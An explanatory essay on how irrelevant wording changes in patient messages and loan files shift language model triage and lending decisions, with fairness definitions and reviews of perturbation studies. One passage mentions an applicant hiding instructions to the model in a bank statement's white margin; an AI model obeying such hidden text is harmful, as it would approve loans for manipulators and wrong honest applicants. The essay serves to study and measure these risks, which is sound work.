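# Why small input changes matter when language models make medical and lending decisions

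## How language models enter medical and credit decisions, and what an input perturbation is

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now give medical advice and can help with lending decisions. Their answers can depend on the wording of a request as well as the facts in it. Bean, Payne and colleagues report in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* that two people in a University of Oxford experiment described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to the same model and got opposite advice: one to lie down in a dark room, the other to seek emergency care.

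The two conversations differed in more than wording. Both people mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the one who got the right advice said that the headache had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is a classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain, so a doctor would have taken notice of it too. A single pair of conversations also cannot show whether the model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, would have given the same answer if the same person had sent the same message twice. The wording can be blamed only if both people reported the same facts and the difference in advice is more than chance.

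### From text to a decision

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the tokens so far and computes a score for every token that could come next. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring token, and at temperature 0 the program simply takes that token every time. At higher temperatures it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which engineers call sampling. The new token joins the text and the computation runs again, until the answer is complete. Many recent models write out a passage of reasoning first, and then the final answer depends on that passage too.

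A misspelled word usually breaks into different tokens from the correct one, so the model starts from different numbers. Nothing in the formula marks the difference as unimportant. If the model gives the same answer anyway, that is because training happened to make it insensitive to the typo.

A language model produces text, and someone has to extract a decision from it. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on mortgage decisions. The prompt listed the details of an application and nine standard reasons for refusing one, and asked for a two-line reply, with one line beginning "Decision:" and the other "Reasons:". The models ran at temperature 0, and a pattern-matching script extracted "approve" or "deny" and the numbers of the reasons. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked five models three yes-or-no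 questions about each patient: whether the patient can manage at home, whether an in-person visit is warranted, and whether to allocate a resource such as a blood test, a scan or a referral. The study asked each model three times and took the majority answer.

When a model's output is reduced to a single label, a small change in probability can reverse the decision in a borderline case. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model gives "deny" a probability of 0.51 for one version of an application and 0.49 for another, and "approve" is the only other option. At temperature 0, the model always denies the first version and always approves the second. With sampling, the change in wording barely affects the odds, but either version is denied about half the time.

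### Where the models are in use

In medicine, patients are the most numerous users. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026, and 34% said they use chatbots for at least one health purpose. A quarter use them to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor, which is a triage decision (a judgement of how urgently somebody needs care). The health policy organisation KFF (2026) put the share who use AI for health information at least monthly at 29% in May 2026, up from 17% in June 2024. In a March 2026 KFF poll, 19% of those who used AI this way gave the cost of seeing a doctor as a major reason, and those people may have nobody to catch a bad answer.

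Hospitals have also adopted generative AI quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 American hospitals and found that 77% used generative AI, the broad class of tools that includes language models. The most common use was writing up notes from recorded consultations. Hospitals also used it to communicate with patients: 42% used it to write messages for the patient portal, the website through which patients and clinics correspond, and 32% had a chatbot for patients. AI for clinical decision support, software that advises a clinician about a particular patient, was in use at 54% of hospitals, but that figure combines language models with older predictive software and doesn't show how many hospitals use each. The survey had no separate question about triage of incoming messages.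 TechTarget reports that some clinics use machine learning to route messages to the right member of staff, though this may not involve a language model.

Doctors themselves report more modest use. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72% of respondents used at least one AI tool in their practice. (The survey's headline figure of 81% also counts doctors who are unsure which tools their practice offers.) Only 19% used AI to draft replies to portal messages, and 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. In Britain, *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (November 2025) found that 25% of 1,005 general practitioners reported using generative AI in clinical practice.

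Most of these tools assist rather than decide. Clinicians read AI-drafted messages before they go out, and Patient Care Online (2026) reported on a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care portal conversations in which the drafts often missed clinical context and needed editing. Systems that decide are rarer. The closest example is a pilot in Utah, where the state lets an AI agent from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, with doctors reviewing the output for the first 250 patients (*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). An AI agent does not necessarily use a language model to make the renewal decision itself. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the company's results for the first five months, when the pilot was still in its supervised phase. The system recommended renewal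 in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, but the reviewers worked for Doctronic and the sample was small. In May 2026 the state was still considering whether to make the pilot conditional on access to a patient's existing health record, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Without that record, the system's output depends more on what the patient types.

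A chatbot that a patient consults at home falls in between, because the patient makes the decision but no professional looks at the advice first.

There is much less data on lending. According to figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite, 38% of mortgage lenders had adopted AI in 2024, and 63% of those adopters relied on outside products for document classification, underwriting and risk scoring. (Underwriting is the step at which a lender judges whether an applicant is a safe enough risk.) The 38% covers AI of every kind and is two years old, so we can infer little from it about lenders' use of language models in late 2026. A language model can pull figures out of payslips and bank statements, or summarise a file and suggest a decision to the underwriter. It can pick the reasons given for a refusal, which matter because a rejected applicant has to know what to fix before applying again. It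 can also sort customer complaints and draft the replies.

Most experiments treat the model's output as the decision and leave out the person who would review it in practice. They measure changes in the model's recommendation, but how many of those changes reach a patient or borrower depends on the reviewer. Gourabathina and colleagues list this among the limitations of their own work.

### Perturbations, flips and noise

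An input perturbation is a deliberate change to the text a model receives. Researchers make roughly four kinds of these changes to imitate differences that occur anyway.

| Kind | Original | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Surface noise (typos, spacing) | I have had stomach pain since Monday. | i have had stomache  pain since monday |
| Style (tone, dialect, hedging) | I have had stomach pain since Monday. | Sorry to bother you, this is probably silly, but I have had stomach pain since Monday. |
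| Format (field order, answer options) | A loan file with income first and loan amount second | The same file with loan amount first and income second |
| Identity cue (gender, name, neighbourhood) | An application for a home in a mostly White neighbourhood | The same application for a home in a mostly Hispanic neighbourhood |

The kinds of input perturbation overlap. Dialect is part of a writer's style, but it also gives information about where the writer comes from. A neighbourhood is a proxy for race, meaning a feature that carries information about a protected trait without naming it.

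A perturbation preserves meaning if it leaves every fact relevant to the decision unchanged. A doubled space clearly does, but with a change of tone it can be hard to tell. A patient who writes "this pain is killing me" may be in worse pain or may just write colourfully, and a doctor might reasonably want to know which. Sex is often a medical fact as well as an identity cue. Before swapping or removing patients' gender, Gourabathina and colleagues excluded every case that contained a term from a list of gender-specific words. They also had GPT-4o rewrite messages in a more emotional or more uncertain tone, based on examples they had selected by hand. Real anxious patients may write differently from these imitations.

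A matched pair is two versions of one case that differ only in the feature being tested. Agarwal and colleagues built 8,373 matched pairs from real mortgage applications. Both versions had the same applicant income, loan amount, debts relative to income, loan size relative to the home's value, loan purpose and loan type. The neighbourhood differed in the minority share of its population and, slightly, in its income level, which the researchers could match only to within 10%.

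If the model's decision differs between the two versions, that is a flip. The flip rate is the share of cases that flip. With N cases, where d(x) is the decision on the original text and d(x′) the decision on the changed one,

flip rate = (number of cases with d(x) ≠ d(x′)) / N

An average can hide flips completely. Suppose a rewording moves ten patients in a hundred from "see a doctor" to "stay at home" and moves ten others the opposite way. The share of patients whom the model sends to a doctor stays the same, but twenty people have received different advice. Individual instability means that decisions flip under changes that should not matter, whichever group the flips affect. If the flips run mostly in one direction, and that direction depends on race or sex, the result is a group disparity, which is a systematic difference in outcomes between groups whose relevant facts are the same.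 A model can have a lot of either problem and very little of the other.

Answers can also flip by chance. Rerun noise is the flip rate when somebody submits the identical text twice. If a model answers "visit" with probability p, and the two runs are independent, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% at p = 0.9. Taking the majority of three runs, as Gourabathina and colleagues did, lowers this to about 5%. Temperature 0 should remove rerun noise entirely, and did for Agarwal and colleagues, who ran the models on their own hardware, but commercial services do not always reproduce an answer exactly even at that setting. A flip rate of 12% after rewording is probably due mostly to the rewording if rerun noise is 1%, but could be mostly chance if it is 10%.

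The changes described so far are natural variation, which arises because people write differently and software lays out forms differently. Input can also be changed deliberately to attack the system. An applicant might hide an instruction to the model in the white margin of a bank statement, or try fifty phrasings until one gets approved. A single wording that breaks the system is enough for an attacker, whereas the risk from natural variation depends on how often ordinary wordings break it and which users are affected.

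### The argument in premises

The case that small input changes create risks to safety and fairness rests on four premises, and what follows tests each of them.

1. The change is irrelevant to the decision.
2. Competent humans ignore it.
3. Language models do not ignore it.
4. The resulting errors harm people, and harm some groups more than others.

The premises can fail separately. If emotional tone carries information about how ill someone is, a model should respond to it, and the argument does not apply. If doctors and loan officers waver as much as the models do, the instability is still a defect, but replacing a person with a model has not made it worse. Legal duties complicate this, since a lender may not discriminate by race however its human staff used to behave. Whether models ignore a change is easiest to measure, and the answer depends heavily on the model and the year.

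The claim about harm needs the most care, because a flip is only a difference between two answers. If the question has a single right answer, at least one of them is wrong, but counting flips doesn't show which one or how much the error matters. Gourabathina and colleagues point out that the two kinds of triage error have different consequences. Recommending too much care leads to unnecessary visits and tests, while recommending too little delays needed treatment. The claim also involves both safety and fairness. Typos could make a model less safe for everybody equally, which would be bad but not unfair. The effect is unfair only if the features that trigger flips are more common in some groups' writing, or if the model responds to the group itself.

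## Why a decision should not depend on irrelevant wording

If a rewording changes no relevant facts, the right decision stays the same. So if a model's decision changes, at least one of its two answers is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) used the same idea more broadly in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*. They estimated the accuracy of classifiers without an answer key, partly by looking for predictions that could not all be true together, and came within a few percent of the true accuracy on four datasets.

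### What a flip rate reveals about error

Take N cases, each in two versions, and suppose there are only two possible decisions. Every case that flips contributes exactly one wrong answer. A case that doesn't flip contributes either none or two. Let f be the flip rate and s the share of cases that the model gets wrong in both versions. Then

number of wrong answers = N·f + 2N·s

and since there are 2N answers in all,

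average error = f/2 + s

The share s can't be negative, so the average error rate over the two versions is at least half the flip rate. For example, a flip rate of 6% means an average error rate of at least 3%. With more than two possible decisions, both answers to a flipped case can be wrong, so the equation no longer holds, but the lower bound still holds.

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, derive a general form of this bound for multiple-choice tests in which they reorder the options. If a model answers K versions of every question with average accuracy A, the share of questions on which its answer changes at least once is no more than K(1 − A). The average error is therefore at least that share divided by K. Testing more wordings usually reveals more changed answers, but each one then guarantees less error. If the answer changes for 20% of messages across ten wordings,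 the average error is only guaranteed to be at least 2%.

The bound holds whatever caused the decision to flip. A model that gives contradictory answers to identical text has also given a wrong answer. Variation between reruns therefore affects whether the flip can be attributed to the wording, but there is an error either way.

A careless rewrite is a bigger problem because it can change the right answer. If it does so in a share c of the cases, some flips may be correct, and the guaranteed minimum error rate falls to (f − c)/2, where f is the flip rate. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) told language models to rewrite consumers' complaints about financial firms while preserving every fact, then had two other models check a sample. One checker found a change that could reasonably affect the outcome in 3.3% of the rewrites it checked, and the other found one in 11.7%. In the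 worst case, where every such change reversed the right answer, a flip rate of 6% would guarantee an error rate of at least 1.35% by the first checker's count. By the second's, there would be no guaranteed minimum.

### How a steady average hides flips

Steady accuracy can hide flips just as a steady share of patients sent to a doctor can. Suppose a model sorts 10,000 patient messages and gets 90% of them right, both before and after someone rewords them all. Those totals are consistent with this:

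| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 8,600 | 400 |
| Wrong before | 400 | 600 |

The wording changed the advice for 800 patients, a flip rate of 8%. Half of that 8%, plus the 6% of cases that the model got wrong both times, gives an average error rate of 10%. The worst-case error, which counts every case that the model gets wrong under at least one wording, is 14%. Two wordings can each give 90% accuracy with any flip rate from zero to 20%.

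Real models show this kind of cancellation. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions and ran each question 20 times with the nonsense and 20 times without. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy moved by no more than 0.9 percentage points on any of four benchmarks, but on the worst-affected tenth of questions it fell by between 4 and 12 points after a correction for chance. On one benchmark, Grok 4.20's overall accuracy moved by 0.1 points while its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth fell by 21. The experiment is good evidence that averages can hide changes in individual answers. It doesn't show how many answers a patient's spelling would change, because thousands of nonsense words are a stranger input than a typo, and the researchers switched the models' reasoning off or set it to the minimum.

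Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, whether it is under-triage (advising less urgent care than the case needs) or over-triage (advising more). Suppose a missed emergency does as much harm as 50 needless visits (an invented figure), and the model's 1,000 mistakes on the original messages are half missed emergencies and half needless visits. The total harm, measured in needless visits, is 500 × 50 + 500 = 25,500. If the rewording adds 400 missed emergencies and removes 400 needless visits, accuracy stays at 90% but the total harm rises to 45,100. If it does the opposite, accuracy is still 90% but the total harm falls to 5,900.

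A lender loses money when it makes a bad loan, but most of the harm from a wrongful refusal falls on the applicant, who can lose a home. A lender that tunes its system to reduce its own losses therefore has little reason to look for cases where a small change in wording makes the system reject a good applicant.

### Two formal definitions of fairness

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that similar people should get similar outcomes, which researchers call individual fairness. They allow decisions to involve chance, so a classifier M gives each person x a probability distribution M(x) over the possible outcomes. A function d gives the distance between two people for the purpose of the decision, from 0 for people who are alike in every relevant way to 1 for people who are entirely different. The classifier is fair if, for every pair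 of people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is a measure of the distance between two distributions. This is a Lipschitz condition, the mathematician's term for a rule that outputs may not differ by more than inputs do. If the only outcomes are "approve" and "deny", D can simply be the difference between the two people's chances of approval. Two applicants at a distance of 0.05 may then differ by at most five percentage points.

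A reworded application comes from the same person with the same facts, so the distance between the two versions is zero and the condition requires exactly the same chance of approval. The invented model described earlier gives "deny" a probability of 0.51 for one version of an application and 0.49 for the other. If the operator samples the answer, D is 0.02 and the breach is slight. At temperature 0, the model always denies one version and always approves the other, so D is 1, the largest breach possible. However, sampling decides the application by something close to a coin toss, which the condition permits.

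Dwork and colleagues define their classifier over individuals, but a language model receives only a description of each person. In this sense, individual fairness requires stability under rewording. If two descriptions of one applicant lead to different chances of approval, there is no single M(x) for that applicant, so we can't ask whether similar people get similar treatment.

Dwork and colleagues call justifying the metric d one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They imagine that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) raises the question of what it means for two people to be similar. A lender, for example, would have to decide whether an applicant with a low, steady income is similar to one with a high,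 irregular income. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) proposes asking a panel of experts to score a small sample of pairs, but acknowledges that no sample can guarantee fairness for every pair.

A rewording test only requires someone to judge whether two texts state the same relevant facts, which is much less than a full metric that places every applicant on a scale.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, take a different approach and ask whether the decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. Answering that takes a causal model, a set of equations for which features influence which others, together with background factors U that nobody observes. Write A for the protected trait, X for the person's other features and Ŷ for the decision. The decision is counterfactually fair if

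P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every alternative value a′ of the trait. The left side is the chance of outcome y for the person as they are. To get the right side, one infers the background factors from the person's actual data, sets the trait to a′, and recomputes everything that depends on it.

"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also tend to prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars therefore overcharges people of that race, even if it doesn't record race.

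Writing style can act as a proxy for a protected trait. Suppose that people who grew up speaking another language make more grammatical mistakes in their applications but repay just as reliably. A model that marks down bad grammar then disadvantages people by national origin, even though no application mentions it. No protected trait causes a random typo, so a model can react to one and still be counterfactually fair, but individual fairness rules out that reaction. An audit that checks only for group disparity will miss it.

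Counterfactual fairness is also much stricter than stability under rewording, so a lender could pass every rewording test and still not meet it. Kusner and colleagues prove that a decision is counterfactually fair if it uses only features that the protected trait does not influence. But race can influence income, through schooling and the job market, and no lender will ignore income. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that the definition is nearly equivalent to equal approval rates across groups.

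A matched pair that changes only a name is a narrower test than the definition, because a person of another race might also have lived elsewhere and written differently. Someone has to decide how much else should change along with the name. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that this means choosing which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one close to the actual world, which is the same problem as choosing the distance measure d.

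### When one system decides for everybody

A decision can be arbitrary as well as inaccurate or discriminatory. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, distinguishes two meanings of the word. A decision can be arbitrary because the decision-maker is inconsistent, so that identical people get different results on different days. It can also be arbitrary because the rule has no good reason behind it, even if it is applied consistently, as when a coach picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes. A language model at temperature 0 may give the same answer to the same text every time, but if a stray comma changes its decision, the decision is arbitrary in the second sense, because a comma is not a good reason to treat someone differently.

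The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision, taken alone, usually doesn't wrong anybody. A private lender with an arbitrary rule mostly hurts its own profits, and it has no duty to applicants to make money efficiently. Refusing people because of their race is wrong, but for other reasons. A rejected applicant can also go to another lender, whose arbitrary rule will be different. But when many lenders rely on one system, the same people meet the same mistake everywhere. Excluding them from something as important as credit needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule can't provide. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), which Creel co-wrote, adds that few organisations can afford to build their own systems, and that the spread of large pre-trained models makes standardised errors more likely.

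Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants, and 100,000 creditworthy people apply to all five. If the lenders' mistakes are independent, only one person will be refused by all five. If the lenders all run the same model on the same file, 10,000 will. The average applicant gets half a wrongful refusal in both cases, but with a shared model the refusals all fall on the same 10,000 people. Similarly, if a patient unknowingly gets a second opinion from the model that gave the first, it can repeat the first one's mistake.

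Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think this worry is overblown. Their main case is hiring. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. The arithmetic above assumes that each lender approves everyone over a fixed bar. Hedden and Raghavan grant that separate algorithms would let more people through in that case, but only because the assumption allows for more places. They regard lending as similar to hiring, since creditors have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend. They also doubt that separate decision-makers err independently. Hiring managers, for example, tend to share a bias against non-native accents. Discrimination may also be easier to find and remove in a single algorithm.

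The point about fixed places applies partly to mortgages. A bank may approve everyone who meets its criteria this month, but its funds help determine how strict those criteria are. The point is much weaker for medical advice. A chatbot that wrongly tells one patient to stay at home does not send another to hospital, so shared errors can increase the number of people who get bad advice from every source. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work. Their point about correlated human errors applies everywhere, so the true contrast is smaller than one person against 10,000.

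If a typo caused the refusal, the applicant will probably not make the same typo again, and a second application to the same model may succeed. But a dialect, or the habits of someone writing in a second language, will appear in every application that person sends. The scale argument is therefore strongest for persistent features of a person's writing, which are also the most likely to correlate with ethnicity or education.

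Using several different models would help in some cases. Zhang and colleagues compared eight models and found that the questions on which irrelevant text changed one model's performance were almost no help in predicting which questions would cause problems for another.

According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel's preferred remedy is for individual firms to add some randomness to their decisions. That would spread the errors around, but it would also deliberately increase rerun noise. A lottery between two nearly equal loan applicants might be defensible, but chance should not determine how a suspected heart attack is handled.

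The textbook chapter argues that even a lone arbitrary decision is wrong when the stakes are this serious, because respect for the people affected requires that decisions be made for reasons. We would not tolerate a lender that tossed a coin, it says, even if there were another lender across the street. On this view, making arbitrary decisions at scale makes the wrong worse.

### Borderline cases, informative tone and stable mistakes

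Any yes-or-no rule has to change its answer somewhere. If a lender refuses applicants whose debts exceed 40% of their income, two nearly identical people at 39.9% and 40.1% will get opposite decisions. This is a fair defence of cut-offs, but it doesn't justify changing a decision because an applicant misspelled "mortgage", since the misspelling doesn't affect their debts or income.

When a case has one right answer and a model changes its answer because of irrelevant wording, at least one of its answers is wrong, so counting these changes gives a minimum number of errors. This doesn't hold when a case has no single right answer. Two good doctors might disagree about whether a patient needs a visit, and then neither of the model's answers is clearly wrong. Changed answers are therefore the strongest evidence of error in cases where clinicians agree.

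A model can be unsure about a case that is not itself ambiguous, so calling a case borderline will often mean only that the model was unsure. Ok and colleagues found, across 41 open models, that changes in wording flip answers mostly on questions where the model's two leading answers are nearly tied. A question that flipped had a smaller gap between those answers than a stable one about 85% of the time, yet these were benchmark questions with a marked correct answer. Zhang and colleagues had three models rate how ambiguous each question was, and found that the ratings were unrelated to how much irrelevant text changed performance. The tested model's own uncertainty was modestly related to that change.

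Even when it is unclear whether a patient has an emergency, the two possible answers are not equally good. If a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless visit, advising the visit is better whenever the chance of an emergency is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. A patient whose estimated risk is near the middle of the model's range is far above that threshold.

A harder objection is that tone can be evidence. Anxiety is sometimes part of an illness, and a sense of impending doom is a recognised symptom of a heart attack, so a doctor who ignored a patient's evident terror would do a worse job.

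We should accept this objection for medicine, but it doesn't excuse every response to tone. If fear is evidence of serious illness, a frightened message should make the advice more urgent. The objection therefore doesn't justify a model that becomes less likely to recommend care when the patient sounds frightened, or one that takes fear seriously from men and discounts it from women. It also doesn't justify changing a decision because of typos or extra spaces. The objection is weaker in lending, because an applicant's nervousness reveals little about their debts. Even if clumsy writing did predict default, the red-car example shows why a lender might have to ignore it. A sensible precaution is to decide what is relevant before looking at any results, as Priest did by classing vocabulary, grammar and politeness as irrelevant to a complaint, and evidence and severity of harm as relevant.

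Finally, a model can be perfectly stable and still wrong. In the formula f/2 + s, reducing f to zero does not reduce s and may increase it. Dwork and colleagues note that a classifier that treats everybody identically always satisfies their condition, so a program that refused every loan would count as individually fair. Ok and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they tested a method that combines a model's answers to the same question with the options listed in one order and then in reverse. The method cut the flip rate, but partly because the model settled on the same wrong answer each time. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes a related trade-off in conversation, where measures that stop a model from abandoning a right answer under pressure can also make it worse at correcting a wrong one when the user supplies evidence.

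A test of stability therefore needs a positive control, a change to a relevant fact that ought to alter the decision. If a patient adds that the terrible headache came on suddenly and the model still recommends a dark room, the unchanged answer adds to the danger.

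## Experiments that reword patient messages

Researchers can test whether language models ignore irrelevant wording by changing the spelling or tone of a patient's message and comparing the advice given for each version. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested nine kinds of change. The team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), presented the work in June 2025 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness in computing. *Sense and Sensitivity*, the 2026 study with the same lead author, used the same three triage questions.

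### The MIT experiment

The cases came from a set of 100 cancer patients' questions, each with a short medical summary written by GPT-4, and from 175 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. The researchers dropped every case in which the patient's sex might matter medically, such as ovarian or prostate cancer. That left 61 cancer cases and 147 Reddit posts, a total of 208, although the paper elsewhere gives the total as 225.

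Simple scripts made five of the nine changes. They turned full stops into exclamation marks, put the text into capitals, put it into lower case, inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions, and added spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of positions. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, made the other four. It swapped the patient's gender, removed gender markers, added hedges such as "maybe" and "I think", and added "colourful" language (exclamations and intensifiers).

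Four models from 2023 and 2024 then answered the messages: GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med, a model built for medicine. They replied in free text, as a doctor would. Llama-3-8B was then used to extract the answers to the three questions from each reply: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should visit a clinician, and whether they should get a resource such as a lab test.

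The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so they could give different answers to identical text. The researchers therefore ran every version three times, measured how often the decision changed between runs of the original message, and subtracted that rate from how often it changed after rewording. The published "treatment shift rate" is the difference. A figure of 12.9 for colourful language means that rewording changed about 13 more decisions per 100 cases than rerunning the original message did. The main results leave out the rerun rate, so they don't show what share of decisions changed in total.

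The effect was largest on the question of managing at home. These are averages over the four models, in percentage points above rerun noise:

| Change to the message | Advice on managing at home changed | Changed towards less care | Wrongly changed towards less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
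| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra whitespace | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The last column relies on doctors' own answers, which the researchers had for 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts, or roughly 137 patients. The paper reports an average of 4.1 points for that column, but the nine rows average 3.6. Either average amounts to about five or six patients per model.

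### Which way the advice moved

The first column of figures counts changes in both directions, so it doesn't support the description in MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* of a 7 to 9 percent increase in self-management suggestions. Subtracting the second column, which counts changes towards less care, leaves the changes towards more care. For colourful language, these were 6.4 points towards more care and 6.5 towards less, which almost cancel. Typos mostly made the models more cautious, with about 6 points towards more care and 1 towards less. Putting the message in lower case mostly made them less cautious.

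Advice on visits shifted more consistently. Compared with the reruns, extra whitespace increased flips away from a visit by 4.0 points and reduced flips towards one by 3.0 points, a net shift of 7.0 points away from visits. All nine changes led the models to recommend fewer visits on balance, by 1 to 7 points. These estimates are rough because most of the underlying rates have margins of error of one to three points.

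Overall accuracy did not change, so the rewordings must have corrected about as many decisions as they made wrong. But more of the errors were under-triage.

The researchers also ran the models at temperature 0, which should remove variation between reruns. The paper's text says 24% of recommendations flipped, against an assumed baseline of zero, but its table also lists 24% for the unaltered messages. If the table is right, capitals raised the flip rate on managing at home by only 0.2 percentage points, and colourful language raised it by 1.5. This check can't confirm the main result until someone resolves the discrepancy.

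### Rewrites by a small model

Llama-3-8B wrote the colourful and uncertain versions, which had the two largest effects on advice about managing at home. Its instructions for colourful language were to add words such as "really" and "very", but "very tired" describes a different symptom from "tired". The colourful messages were also 10 to 15% longer than the originals. The researchers looked over the rewrites by hand but don't report how many preserved the facts. Some of the 12.9 points may therefore come from reasonable responses to messages whose meaning had changed.

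At least one printed example is clearly wrong. The message should have had its gender markers removed, but it contains the entry "Gender: male" for a patient who was a woman in the original.

The five scripted changes carry much less of this risk, since changing capital letters, for example, doesn't alter the symptoms described. They changed advice on managing at home by 5.4 to 7.0 points, and these are the study's most trustworthy figures. Llama-3-8B was also used to extract the decisions, but this is less of a concern. Random extraction errors would also appear in the reruns, so the subtraction should remove most of them, and the researchers checked the extracted labels by hand.

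### Women and men

Gourabathina and colleagues report that after they added extra whitespace to patient messages, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. When the question was whether a patient should come in for a visit, most of the nine changes they tested altered the advice more often for women and wrongly reduced women's care more often. Advice about managing at home often changed more for men, but the models still wrongly recommended it more often for women.

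Comparing the women and men in the data gives weaker evidence of a group disparity than a matched pair would, because they had different illnesses. Swapping the patient's gender does give a matched comparison, and it changed advice on managing at home by 7.8 points on average. But that average combines women rewritten as men with men rewritten as women, so it can't show which sex gets less care.

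In the printed example of the whitespace change, the stray word "male" appears twice in the middle of a woman's message, once splitting the word "developed". This may be an error in the printed table. But if the models received the same text, the change also added a reference to gender, and the result may not be due to spaces alone.

The researchers also removed all gender markers, asked each model to guess the patient's gender, and found that the model's advice differed between the guessed groups. They take this as a sign that a model's perception of gender affects its advice. However, no model guessed correctly more than 60% of the time. In the cancer cases, GPT-4 recommended urgent action for none of the patients it guessed were women, so its guesses may have depended on how serious the illness looked. If so, the difference in advice could come from the illnesses and have little to do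 with gender.

### Diagnosis in conversation

A second experiment in the same paper tested diagnosis, using 1,333 cases from medical exam questions and dermatology. GPT-4 played a patient who knew only the facts of the case, and an AI doctor asked either one question or several before naming a disease. For comparison, the researchers gave the models the plain case description and a summary of the conversation. They did not test rewordings with colourful or uncertain language, because clinicians had written the cases and there was no patient's style to imitate.

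Accuracy fell by 5.2 to 9.1 points under all seven remaining changes and in all four formats. Random variation between reruns is unlikely to explain this, because it flips answers in both directions and shouldn't lower accuracy every time.

The average loss of accuracy was almost the same in conversations with several questions (7.6 points) as on the plain case descriptions (7.5 points), although the paper describes the problem as amplified in conversation. The difference in task probably explains why overall accuracy held steady in the first experiment but not in this one. A wrong yes-or-no answer becomes right when it flips, but a wrong diagnosis usually changes to another wrong diagnosis, so fewer of the errors cancel out.

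### Paraphrases with a check on meaning

Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, checked much more carefully that rewrites preserved the facts. They had GPT-4o-mini write ten versions of each of 200 medical exam questions, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Three language programs then tested whether each original and its rewrite implied each other. Simpler similarity scores can treat "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as nearly the same. Two more models and one clinician reviewed the rewrites that passed.

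The programs accepted 1,761 of the 2,000 rewrites. They rejected about 12% even though GPT-4o-mini had strict instructions to keep every fact, but some of the rejected rewrites were probably harmless. If a similar share of Llama-3-8B's colourful messages altered a fact, those changes could account for much of the 12.9-point shift in the MIT study.

The researchers tested 16 small open models, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They took whichever of the five answer letters each model rated most probable, so none of the changes in answers came from random variation between runs. On average, 7 to 17% of the rewrites changed a model's answer, depending on the model and the question set. Rephrasing the question itself and replacing clinical terms with lay ones both caused many changes. The effect of lay terms is a concern for chatbots because patients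 write that way. Expanding an abbreviation usually had little effect. As a group, models with extra medical training were no more consistent than general ones.

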